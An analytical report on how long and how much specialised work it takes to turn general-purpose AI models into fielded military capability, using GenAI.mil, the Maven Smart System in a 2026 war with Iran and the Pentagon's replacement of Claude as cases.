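# How large the gap is between general-purpose AI and fielded military capability

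## The two views and how the gap can be measured

The gap between general-purpose AI and fielded military capability is the work and time needed to turn a model anyone can open in a web browser into a system soldiers can rely on in a war. A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task, such as summarising a report, writing software, comparing two plans or describing a photograph. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best level of its time. Older military AI was mostly narrower, such as computer vision software that only picks out vehicles in drone video.

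A fielded capability is a system that ordinary units hold, train on and can use in operations. The American armed forces have a standard list of what may have to change before a new tool counts as one: doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes this list as the framework for how the military adjusts the way it fights. Only materiel refers to the equipment itself, and a frontier model is at most part of that. The rest is specialised work, as are the data, integration, testing, buying and production that any system needs.

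Officials and analysts disagree about how much the specialised work matters. Some hold that a frontier model is already military capability and that the main danger is delay, while others think the model is the easy part compared with the specialised work.

### The case for speed

The most authoritative statement of the first view is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In this memorandum, signed on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race that the faster side wins. Because models improve so quickly, he wrote, the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to get new models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this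 a primary criterion for buying models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater than the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what their users intend.

President Trump took the same position in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. An agency can close this gap in access completely and still have only the model. The memorandum also requires agencies to adapt commercial AI to its intended use and to test it.

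There is a serious argument for adopting general-purpose models quickly. Software copies at almost no cost, so one approval can give a whole workforce access to a model. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, opened in December 2025 and had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July. The same model can also do many jobs without a separate development programme for each. In May, the department told Congress that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the portal to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months (Military Times, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, 2026). These figures are the department's own, for its own programme, and do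 not measure the order's quality. But if they are even roughly right, a staff that plans several times faster could act before its enemy has finished reacting, which might be worth more than a better missile.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) takes the argument furthest, claiming that the first nation to bring AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions) fully into military decision-making "will shape the course of the 21st century". Scale AI sells agent systems for military planning and alerting, so it gains directly if the Pentagon believes this. The paper is more useful where it weakens the sales pitch. The company concedes that the main constraint is now cultural and organisational, and that the Pentagon lacks the doctrine and training to change at the pace needed.

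Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, made the comparison that people repeat most. Fortune (2023) reported that in February 2023 he recalled Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about nuclear weapons and argued that AI-powered autonomy and "decentralized, distributed systems" were as powerful as those weapons. By 2026, in an interview with Gardels in *AI & Drones*, he was calling the changes in Ukraine the largest revolution in military affairs in history. Schmidt also has a stake, through ventures such as White Stork and Swift Beat that develop AI-powered drones for Ukraine.

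Schmidt compared networks of autonomous weapons, not a general-purpose model, to the bomb. Schmidt told Gardels that analysis should cover the whole architecture by which a military sees, decides, communicates and strikes, and complained that American doctrine still serves a different kind of war. The comparison doesn't support the claim that a frontier model is itself a weapon comparable to a nuclear weapon.

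The Pentagon has had difficulty with the 30-day rule in its first year. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to the portal (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, the company expected to open access in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). Users got ChatGPT on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement, and only for unclassified work (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026), although Hegseth's strategy calls for models at all classification levels. Security testing, which involves the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency, took up part of the time.

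This case is an imperfect test of the rule, because the rule is about new models and the Pentagon was admitting a new supplier. Google, by contrast, was already a supplier when the department added Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, an upgrade described in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Still, the Pentagon took nearly seven months to let staff use a familiar commercial product for tasks such as travel forms and logistics paperwork.

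### Five bottlenecks

Steckler, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI and a former Army aviation officer, makes the fullest case for the second view. The Army began work on a new physical fitness test in 2013 and didn't settle on one until June 2025. Steckler argues that changing how the military fights will be harder. Five practical obstacles matter most here, and the examples are Steckler's.

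- Military data are the records, sensor feeds and worked examples that a model needs for military tasks. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to supply its programmes with AI, described the service's data as scattered and unlabelled.
- Integration means connecting a model to sensors, databases, weapons, secure networks and the daily work of a staff. When the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, the drone fitted so badly into the cockpit that overloaded crews had little wish to use it.
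- Doctrine is a military's agreed way of fighting, which its training and organisation follow. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI software update, unsure about using the system in combat.
- Testing, or test and evaluation, covers the trials by which a military establishes that a system works and is safe enough to use. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, made its first flight a year after the 2012 contract and then waited until 2019 for clearance to operate.
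- Procurement is the business of funding, contracting and buying. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire its Global Hawk drone and buy something better suited to electronic warfare, and the appropriations committees in Congress have repeatedly stopped it.

Firms that build AI specifically for the military emphasise the lack of training data. "There is no training set for World War Three", Andrew Markoff of Smack Technologies said in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. He added that models like Claude cannot work out which munitions must be where, and when, across a large operation. Other founders in the article stress that frontier models need a connection to a data centre, and that an enemy can cut the connection or bomb the centre. Smack had just raised $32 million to sell military-specific AI, so Markoff, like Scale AI, has a commercial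 interest in the comparison. He was speaking in March 2026 about the models then available. A better model could remove the weakness in planning, but it would not supply records of a war that nobody has fought or restore a lost connection.

Steckler's evidence is weakened by how much of it concerns machines. An unmanned helicopter can crash into a ship, so its six years of trials are a poor guide to how long a planning assistant should take. Steckler grants that software is simpler to build and scale than drones, and cheaper to test. But the update that the captain left uninstalled was also software. The delays are also partly a matter of choice. Ukraine cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks once it was fighting for survival. Steckler expects that a total war would also remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles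 in the United States, but not the shortage of components or the labour of integration.

The two sides' lists of bottlenecks are oddly similar. Hegseth's "blockers" include data sharing, approvals to run software on military networks, testing and contracting. He also wrote that an AI-first force has to redesign its processes and operational concepts as if today's AI had existed when people first drew them up, which is a demand for new doctrine. Both sides accept that the bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about whether these slow the use of a military capability that already exists, or whether resolving them is part of what makes AI a military capability.

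The difference between the two views matters for testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered a cut of nearly 74 percent in the staff of its operational testing office, and two former directors of testing warned that troops would get new tools that fail when it matters most. The cut gets capability to troops sooner if the trials were mostly paperwork, but if commanders used them to learn when a system goes wrong, troops will also know less about the systems they receive. The second reading seems the safer assumption for a frontier model, which can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

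### Usable, fielded, decisive

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using "capability" for three different things. A system is usable when it has helped in one operation, perhaps with the maker's engineers in the room. It is fielded when ordinary units across a force have it, train on it and can use it without those engineers. It is decisive when its effect against a capable enemy who jams, deceives and adapts is large enough to settle a war or make a rival give way.

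GenAI.mil shows how easily distribution, usability and combat effectiveness can be confused. Its 1.7 million users pass any reasonable test of distribution, and it could fairly be called fielded as an office tool. But ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform with approval for unclassified work only, so a staff cannot put a secret war plan into them, and the number of users doesn't measure combat effectiveness. The Airborne Corps order was for an exercise. It is good evidence that a model is usable by a planning staff, but it is not evidence that the model would help defeat an enemy.

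*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) takes a position between the two camps that makes more sense once "usable" and "fielded" are treated as separate thresholds. Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, finds that the lag between innovation and use has shrunk from years to months, while doctrine, training and oversight have not kept up. This means armed forces now reach "usable" quickly but "fielded" slowly. In one of Kreps's examples, a US soldier on a Pacific exercise paired a reconnaissance drone with a small attack drone to improve targeting, with no directive or training for it. The tactic worked in permissive conditions, but there was no manual that would have let other units repeat it.

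Advocates of speed tend to offer evidence about the first threshold and draw conclusions about the third. Scale AI predicts that AI will have a decisive effect on the century, but the two systems it describes in support are still in development. Sceptics do the reverse. Steckler accepts that AI has greatly sped up American targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, but replies that the strikes brought no strategic success. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a task and the second is about a war. The lack of a decisive effect does not show that the software was useless to the people using it.

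The nuclear comparison leaves out the middle threshold. In 1945 the United States had a couple of atomic bombs and a few specially trained crews. That was enough to affect how the war ended, and hardly anyone had to change how they fought. Schmidt's own account of Ukraine, which discusses whole systems and outdated training pipelines, suggests that AI does require such changes. If it didn't, slow fielding would hardly matter.

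### A yardstick for real cases

Readers can compare cases by asking what the general-purpose model contributed, what specialised work surrounded it, how long that work took and from which starting date, and what changed in the outcome.

The opening question is harder than it looks because militaries usually add a frontier model to software that was already useful. The fair comparison is with the same system shortly before the model was added, not with a staff using paper maps. Output, such as the number of plans written, targets processed or pages drafted, is easy to mistake for outcomes. Steckler recalls the hundreds of thousands of attack sorties in Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor guide to who was winning.

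Leaving out the starting date is the most misleading omission in a measurement of the gap. In a hypothetical case, an army starts labelling its drone video in January 2020 and building a secure network to hold it. In June 2024 it signs a contract with a software firm to connect the network to its headquarters. In March 2026 an AI company releases a new frontier model, and the firm adds it to the system. One brigade uses the updated system in an operation that May, and by November 2027 every brigade has it and has been trained to use it.

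| Clock starts at | Time until usable (May 2026) | Time until fielded (November 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of data work, January 2020 | 6 years 4 months | 7 years 10 months |
| Contract, June 2024 | 1 year 11 months | 3 years 5 months |
| Release of the model, March 2026 | 2 months | 1 year 8 months |

An enthusiast can report that the army turned a commercial model into military capability in two months, and a sceptic can report that it took almost eight years. Both have their dates right. The two-month figure is the better guide for a general who wants to know how soon the next model will arrive, because the data and the network are already in place. The eight-year figure in the top row is the better guide for an army that starts with neither, though that army may move faster by copying. It is also the better guide for a rival wondering how much warning it would get, because the years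 spent labelling data and building the network were the part the rival had a chance to notice.

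## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They did much of the targeting work in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software, which shows sensor feeds, maps and strike options on one screen. Maven has included Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, since late 2024. This case offers more public evidence about a frontier model in a large war than any other, but most of it comes from people who built, bought or commanded the system.

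### From drone video to a map of the war

The Maven Smart System is one of the products of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme much older than Claude. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, proposed searching it with computer vision. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the first demonstration, in which a model that a start-up had trained for $120,000 put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration persuaded the deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017.

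The team had algorithms running in Somalia by the end of that year, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. After a contractor worked with the operators, the software began to detect things people had missed, including someone hiding in bushes during a raid, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Google, an early supplier, chose not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir's prototype for displaying the feeds grew into the Maven Smart System.

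The Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps used it to help Ukraine, sending the locations of possible Russian targets, which it called "points of interest". It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the AI had not been ready for snow or tanks, so the Americans gathered new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight.

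Maven was therefore usable about five years after it began, and it is now fielded. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and that the war drove much of the demand.

### How a target passes through the system

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public account of the process. It draws on the Pentagon's demonstrations, Manson's reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. A target found by camera goes through roughly these steps:

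1. Maven collects drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and draws on considerably more today.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each object that looks like a possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and decides whether it is right.
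4. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike the target, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A user chooses one of these options and sends the order from the same screen.
6. The user watches the result through the sensors, and staff assess the damage and decide what to strike next.

The analyst has many errors to catch in step 3. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps.

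Much of the time saved comes from putting all the data in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor recalled spending 97 percent of the time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If those proportions were exact, eliminating the gathering would let the same people do about 33 times as much analysis (1 divided by 0.03), even if neither they nor any model analysed data any faster.

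Claude enters Maven's workflow late, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, a layer of software that gives language models access to the system's data and tools. Manson told Bateman that the language models "aren't finding the targets" in the imagery but are speeding up the steps that lead to a decision. They do this mostly between steps 3 and 4, and again after step 6.

According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a commander can ask the system for a list of targets of one kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, or help an analyst interpret an enemy's intentions and draft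 courses of action. Some uses are clerical. Palantir's documents describe a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a notoriously slow process.

These accounts are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often anyone used them in the Iran war. Palantir's best-known demonstration, in which an analyst questions an AI assistant about the battlefield and acts on its proposals, dates from 2023 and showed planned features in an imagined scenario. The evidence supports a modest description of Claude's role, in which it read, sorted, ranked and drafted, using data that other software had collected and labels that other models had made.

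### The claims about productivity

*Building the Tech Coalition*, an August 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. It found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the corps had helped develop the software it was using. An exercise can reproduce the flow of targets, but it is harder to reproduce the fear of killing the wrong people or an enemy who is trying to deceive the sensors. The publication date matters even more for measuring what a general-purpose model adds. CSET published its findings three months before Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership, so Claude played no part in the hundredfold saving.

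Only one set of publicly available figures can be used to estimate Claude's contribution separately. Manson got the figures from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which was responsible for Maven's computer-vision models. According to Steckler's account of them, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 once Claude was added. By these figures, computer vision increased the rate at least tenfold and Claude increased it another fivefold, for a combined increase of at least fiftyfold.

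The figures are suspiciously round, and they come from one person at an agency with a stake in the programme. The word "process" is also unclear and might mean taking a target from first detection to an approved strike, or only getting it through one stage of the queue.

Strike totals from the war provide a rough check. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), named after the American campaign, reported about 6,000 targets struck by 12 March, the thirteenth day. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days. The table uses the rounded totals.

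| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Share of 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Days 2 to 13 | 5,000 | 417 | 8% |
| Days 14 to 38 | 7,000 | 280 | 6% |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 7% |

At 5,000 targets a day, staff could have processed the whole campaign's targets in 2.6 days. At the rate for computer vision alone, they would have needed 13 days, well within the campaign's 38 days. At fewer than 100 a day, they would have needed more than four months. If the official's figures are right, computer vision, the older and narrower technology, was enough for the number of strikes that took place, and the extra capacity from Claude was unnecessary.

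Claude's contribution could still be important for two reasons. First, staff may examine many candidates for each one they strike. Once they examine about three per strike, an average day of 342 strikes requires more than 1,000 examinations, and the extra capacity starts to matter. Second, daily totals don't measure the value of speed. A mobile missile launcher may stay in place for less than an hour, so finding it in the data ten minutes sooner could decide whether anyone hits it. No public figures show how many such strikes depended on Claude.

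The number of strikes on the opening day is limited evidence of how much Maven sped up targeting. CSIS calls 1,000 strikes in 24 hours a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, but Manson notes in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". The attackers chose the date, so their staffs could have prepared many of the first day's targets weeks earlier, without having to work quickly. Targets that appeared after the fighting started are a better test, but the published totals don't count them separately.

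### What held the bombing back

Striking a target shown on a screen still requires an aircraft or missile within range, a suitable weapon and someone willing to give the order. More software does little to provide any of these. In September, Stanley was still asking whether the supply chains existed to sustain a campaign like the first 38 days for months or years. He said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting them to logistics and procurement.

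The limits were clearest in July, when the United States spent two weeks bombing Iranian forces around the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington the campaign had reached the limit of its effectiveness. The strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, and few designated targets were left. Cooper saw no point in continuing unless the president resumed major combat and struck the 20 percent of targets left over from Operation Epic Fury.

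If the 13,000 targets struck by April were the other 80 percent, the full list held about 16,000, and about 3,000 remained. Staff working at 5,000 a day could process those in less than a day. They had already identified these targets, but striking them required a decision to restart a large war. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was warning privately that a shortage of air defence interceptors could leave American forces and allies exposed, and Trump paused the strikes.

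By that stage, a faster targeting system could only have helped the campaign finish its target list sooner or find new targets, which tend to be less important once a staff has hit the important ones. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a related criticism in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He argues that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory closer.

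### Nine years or sixteen months

The attack on Iran came eight years and ten months after the approval of Project Maven in April 2017, and about sixteen months after the Palantir–Anthropic partnership of November 2024. The time from partnership to military use might be even shorter, because Claude reportedly played a part in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, fourteen months after the partnership. CSIS dates the raid to February. The reports don't specify which Palantir system was involved, and Claude's role remains unclear.

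Both timelines can mislead. The longer one includes setbacks that a later developer could avoid, such as the unusable software in Somalia and Google's withdrawal. After Google left, another company maintained its algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. An army starting now would also have better computer vision from the first day.

The short clock leaves out a good deal of preparation. Palantir was already showing how a language model could work inside its military software in 2023, more than a year before the partnership. It had a platform in daily use, staff who knew the customers and years of data to connect. Anthropic also had to get Claude running on classified networks, which no other frontier AI company had yet done. The sixteen months are a fair measure of how long it took to add a frontier model to a mature targeting system. (The Pentagon has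 since had to start replacing Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over its terms of use.)

Maven is part of a larger, unfinished Pentagon effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Since 2019 the department has been trying to connect the sensors and headquarters of all its services and those of its allies. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had no framework to guide the plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven central to the effort and ordered that Maven become a formal, budgeted programme. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

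Ryan McLean, an Air Force Reserve major who led the Maven Smart System programme as it spread to the combatant commands, described for West Point's Modern War Institute the work that remains. The technical standards that would let military systems exchange data are kept in separate repositories with separate access rules, and some exist only as PDFs, which software can't readily use. An engineer at Fort Bragg and a data officer at Indo-Pacific Command often solve the same problem without knowing of each other's work. McLean worries about a war against a peer, in which connections will keep failing. The war with Iran is a poor guide to how Maven would work with its feeds cut, because Iran, though a serious opponent, could not stop American forces from striking thousands of targets in under two weeks.

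### Fast strikes and an unfinished war

Kayhan Life, an Iranian news site, listed Trump's stated aims in May as destroying Iran's nuclear programme, ending its ability to attack its neighbours and making it easier for Iranians to overthrow their government. CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* reports Cooper's testimony that the bombing campaign had met its objective of significantly degrading Iran's military and had destroyed more than 90 percent of the country's 8,000 naval mines.

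The political results are much more limited. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son took over. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and the two countries signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled in late November. Both sides kept launching strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and Bahrain reported an Iranian attack on 21 November that injured two people. On 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable while tankers were still coming under attack. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and escorting merchant ships, and said it had guided more than 4,000 ships out of the Gulf.

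The strait could remain dangerous after so much destruction because Iran can threaten trade with the small part of its arsenal that survives. Destroying 90 percent of its 8,000 mines leaves up to 800, which a shipping company has to consider before sending a tanker through. Faster targeting helps most when each target destroyed adds to the effect, as with air defences in the first days of a campaign. It helps much less when the enemy needs only a few remaining weapons, and it does hardly anything to persuade Iranians to change their government.

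More than nine months after the attack, the best-equipped test of AI-assisted targeting so far has not settled the war or made Iran give way, so it fails the standard for a decisive effect. One can still reasonably argue that AI was useful, because the war might have gone worse without it. Fewer or slower strikes in the first week could have left Iran with more missiles to fire at American bases and Gulf cities. Nobody can rerun the war without Maven to check, and a targeting system isn't responsible for the aims its owners choose.

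It is also hard to learn how much Maven improved the outcomes of individual missions. McLean, who supports the technology, writes that the Pentagon "shelved" the objective assessment of those outcomes "in the interest of speed".

### Minab and the human decision

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare's earlier report put it above 170. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

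According to Klare, CENTCOM preliminarily concluded that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. Klare also writes that the school got onto an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and attributed it to people. It is established that the military was using Maven in the opening bombardment and that the information about the building was badly out of date. There is no public proof that Maven proposed the school as a target or that Claude handled that target at any stage.

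A failure caused by old data would still be relevant to the case for AI targeting. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. A system that ranks targets from an outdated file will give an old barracks the same rank whether soldiers or schoolchildren are inside. The software could also help by, for example, flagging a building whose surroundings have changed since the last review, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them.

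Officials answer that people make the final decisions. Cooper presented the AI tools in March as a way for "our leaders" to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and human officers are supposed to review every target before a strike order. No public evidence contradicts this account of the procedure, but critics doubt the quality of the review. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warned that approval could become a formality because people tend to trust a machine's output. One officer in Manson's book used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe rapidly agreeing with Maven's detections.

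Software can shape a decision even when a person makes it, as an earlier strike shows. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reconstructs an incident in Syria during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the American screeners had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his account. Maven correctly detected a vehicle and the commander judged it a threat, but he would have had no decision to make without the detection. Shabibi also found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The number of strikes it assisted there is classified, however, so the finding cannot show that Maven caused harm either.

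How much time people have to review each target depends heavily on the pace their commanders set. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported that the 18th Airborne Corps eventually wanted to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. In a cell of 20, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. At the average of 342 strikes a day in Iran, the same 20 people would have had about 17 targets each, or about 42 minutes per target in a twelve-hour shift. These figures are only illustrative, since CENTCOM's staff was probably larger and must also have examined targets it never struck. But they suggest that the number of strikes did not by itself force anyone to review a target in seconds.

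## Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude in the Maven Smart System with other companies' models but kept Palantir's software, the data feeds and the users. This made the change close to a natural experiment, and the time and trouble it took are evidence of how much of Maven's capability lay in the model.

### The contract dispute

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who decides how the military may use Claude. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 27 February 2026,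 the day before the attack on Iran, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to exclude suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about it. On 27 August the California court found that Hegseth had violated the first law and that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case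 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Even a final victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven, because nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

### From one supplier to several

Until the dispute, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The department used it mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the talks with Anthropic, said the department's leaders noticed their dependence on Claude after the raid that captured Maduro. Anthropic officials had called Palantir to ask whether the raid had involved their models. Defense One reported that Michael called this "a whoa moment" and worried that the company might cut off access during an operation.

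The district court found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. But the company could have refused to supply the next model, which would soon have mattered to a military that wants the newest ones.

OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Google and SpaceX, which owns Grok's maker, xAI, reached agreements in the following months. Installing the models took longer. Cameron Stanley said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (17 March 2026) that the Pentagon would need more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using against Iran. The Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 8 June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*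 (2026).

By 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. He told reporters that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest was on track to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The original deadlines had already passed. Trump's six months ran out on 27 August, and the 180 days in a Pentagon removal memo of 5 March ran out on 1 September.

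It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its end-of-September target. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact. He gave no completion date. Michael had already counted Palantir's share of the work as finished, so Sankar may not have been referring to the remaining 10 percent. Michael also didn't say what the 90 percent measured. Counting systems, users or requests would give different figures, and a few heavily customised tools can take longer to move than a hundred simple ones.

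The dates suggest that the Pentagon took roughly two to four and a half months after Trump's order to replace the language model in Maven, its main targeting system. If Stanley's forecast held, the move began after about 17 April, seven weeks after the order. If "months ago" meant at least two months, it was finished by about 10 July, nineteen weeks after the order.

These dates also weaken the experiment, because the new models never handled the same workload. The 38 days of heavy bombing ended in early April, which by Stanley's schedule was before the move began, so the Pentagon fought the most intense part of the war with the model it had just banned. The new models may have had their first serious test in the July strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, but by then few designated targets were left.

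### Why the Pentagon could not just turn on another model

A member of the public can change from Claude to ChatGPT by opening another browser tab. A classified network is closed to the internet, and a model has to pass several kinds of approval before anyone can use it there. The district court's order describes most of them for Claude:

1. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vets the company. Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months.
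2. Officials approve the cloud service for a given sensitivity of data. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation up to Impact Level 5, the top level for unclassified information. Secret data need further approval.
3. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model's security and its behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people.
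4. Engineers connect the approved model to each tool that will use it and take the old one out.

The third step recurs with every new version. A deployed model doesn't change, so the supplier cannot send a small update as it would for ordinary software. Instead, it trains a new model, and the testing begins again. This is one reason Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days is ambitious.

Michael has given much the same explanation. In remarks quoted by CSIS, he said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not easily turn on a few others because integrating a model into protected systems takes a lot of work. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said it was simple to swap out the models and install new ones. The two accounts are compatible because Palantir's platform can send a request to a different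 model with little change to its software, but that model first has to be on the network with permission to read the data.

If a new supplier had started on the day of Trump's order and taken as long as Anthropic to get clearance, it would have finished in late August 2027. Maven was running on other models more than a year before that. The replacement firms must have done some of the vetting earlier, completed it faster or relied on partners that already had clearance. The time the switch took is therefore a good measure of how fast the Pentagon can change between suppliers that are already close to approval, but a poor measure of how fast it could bring in a complete newcomer.

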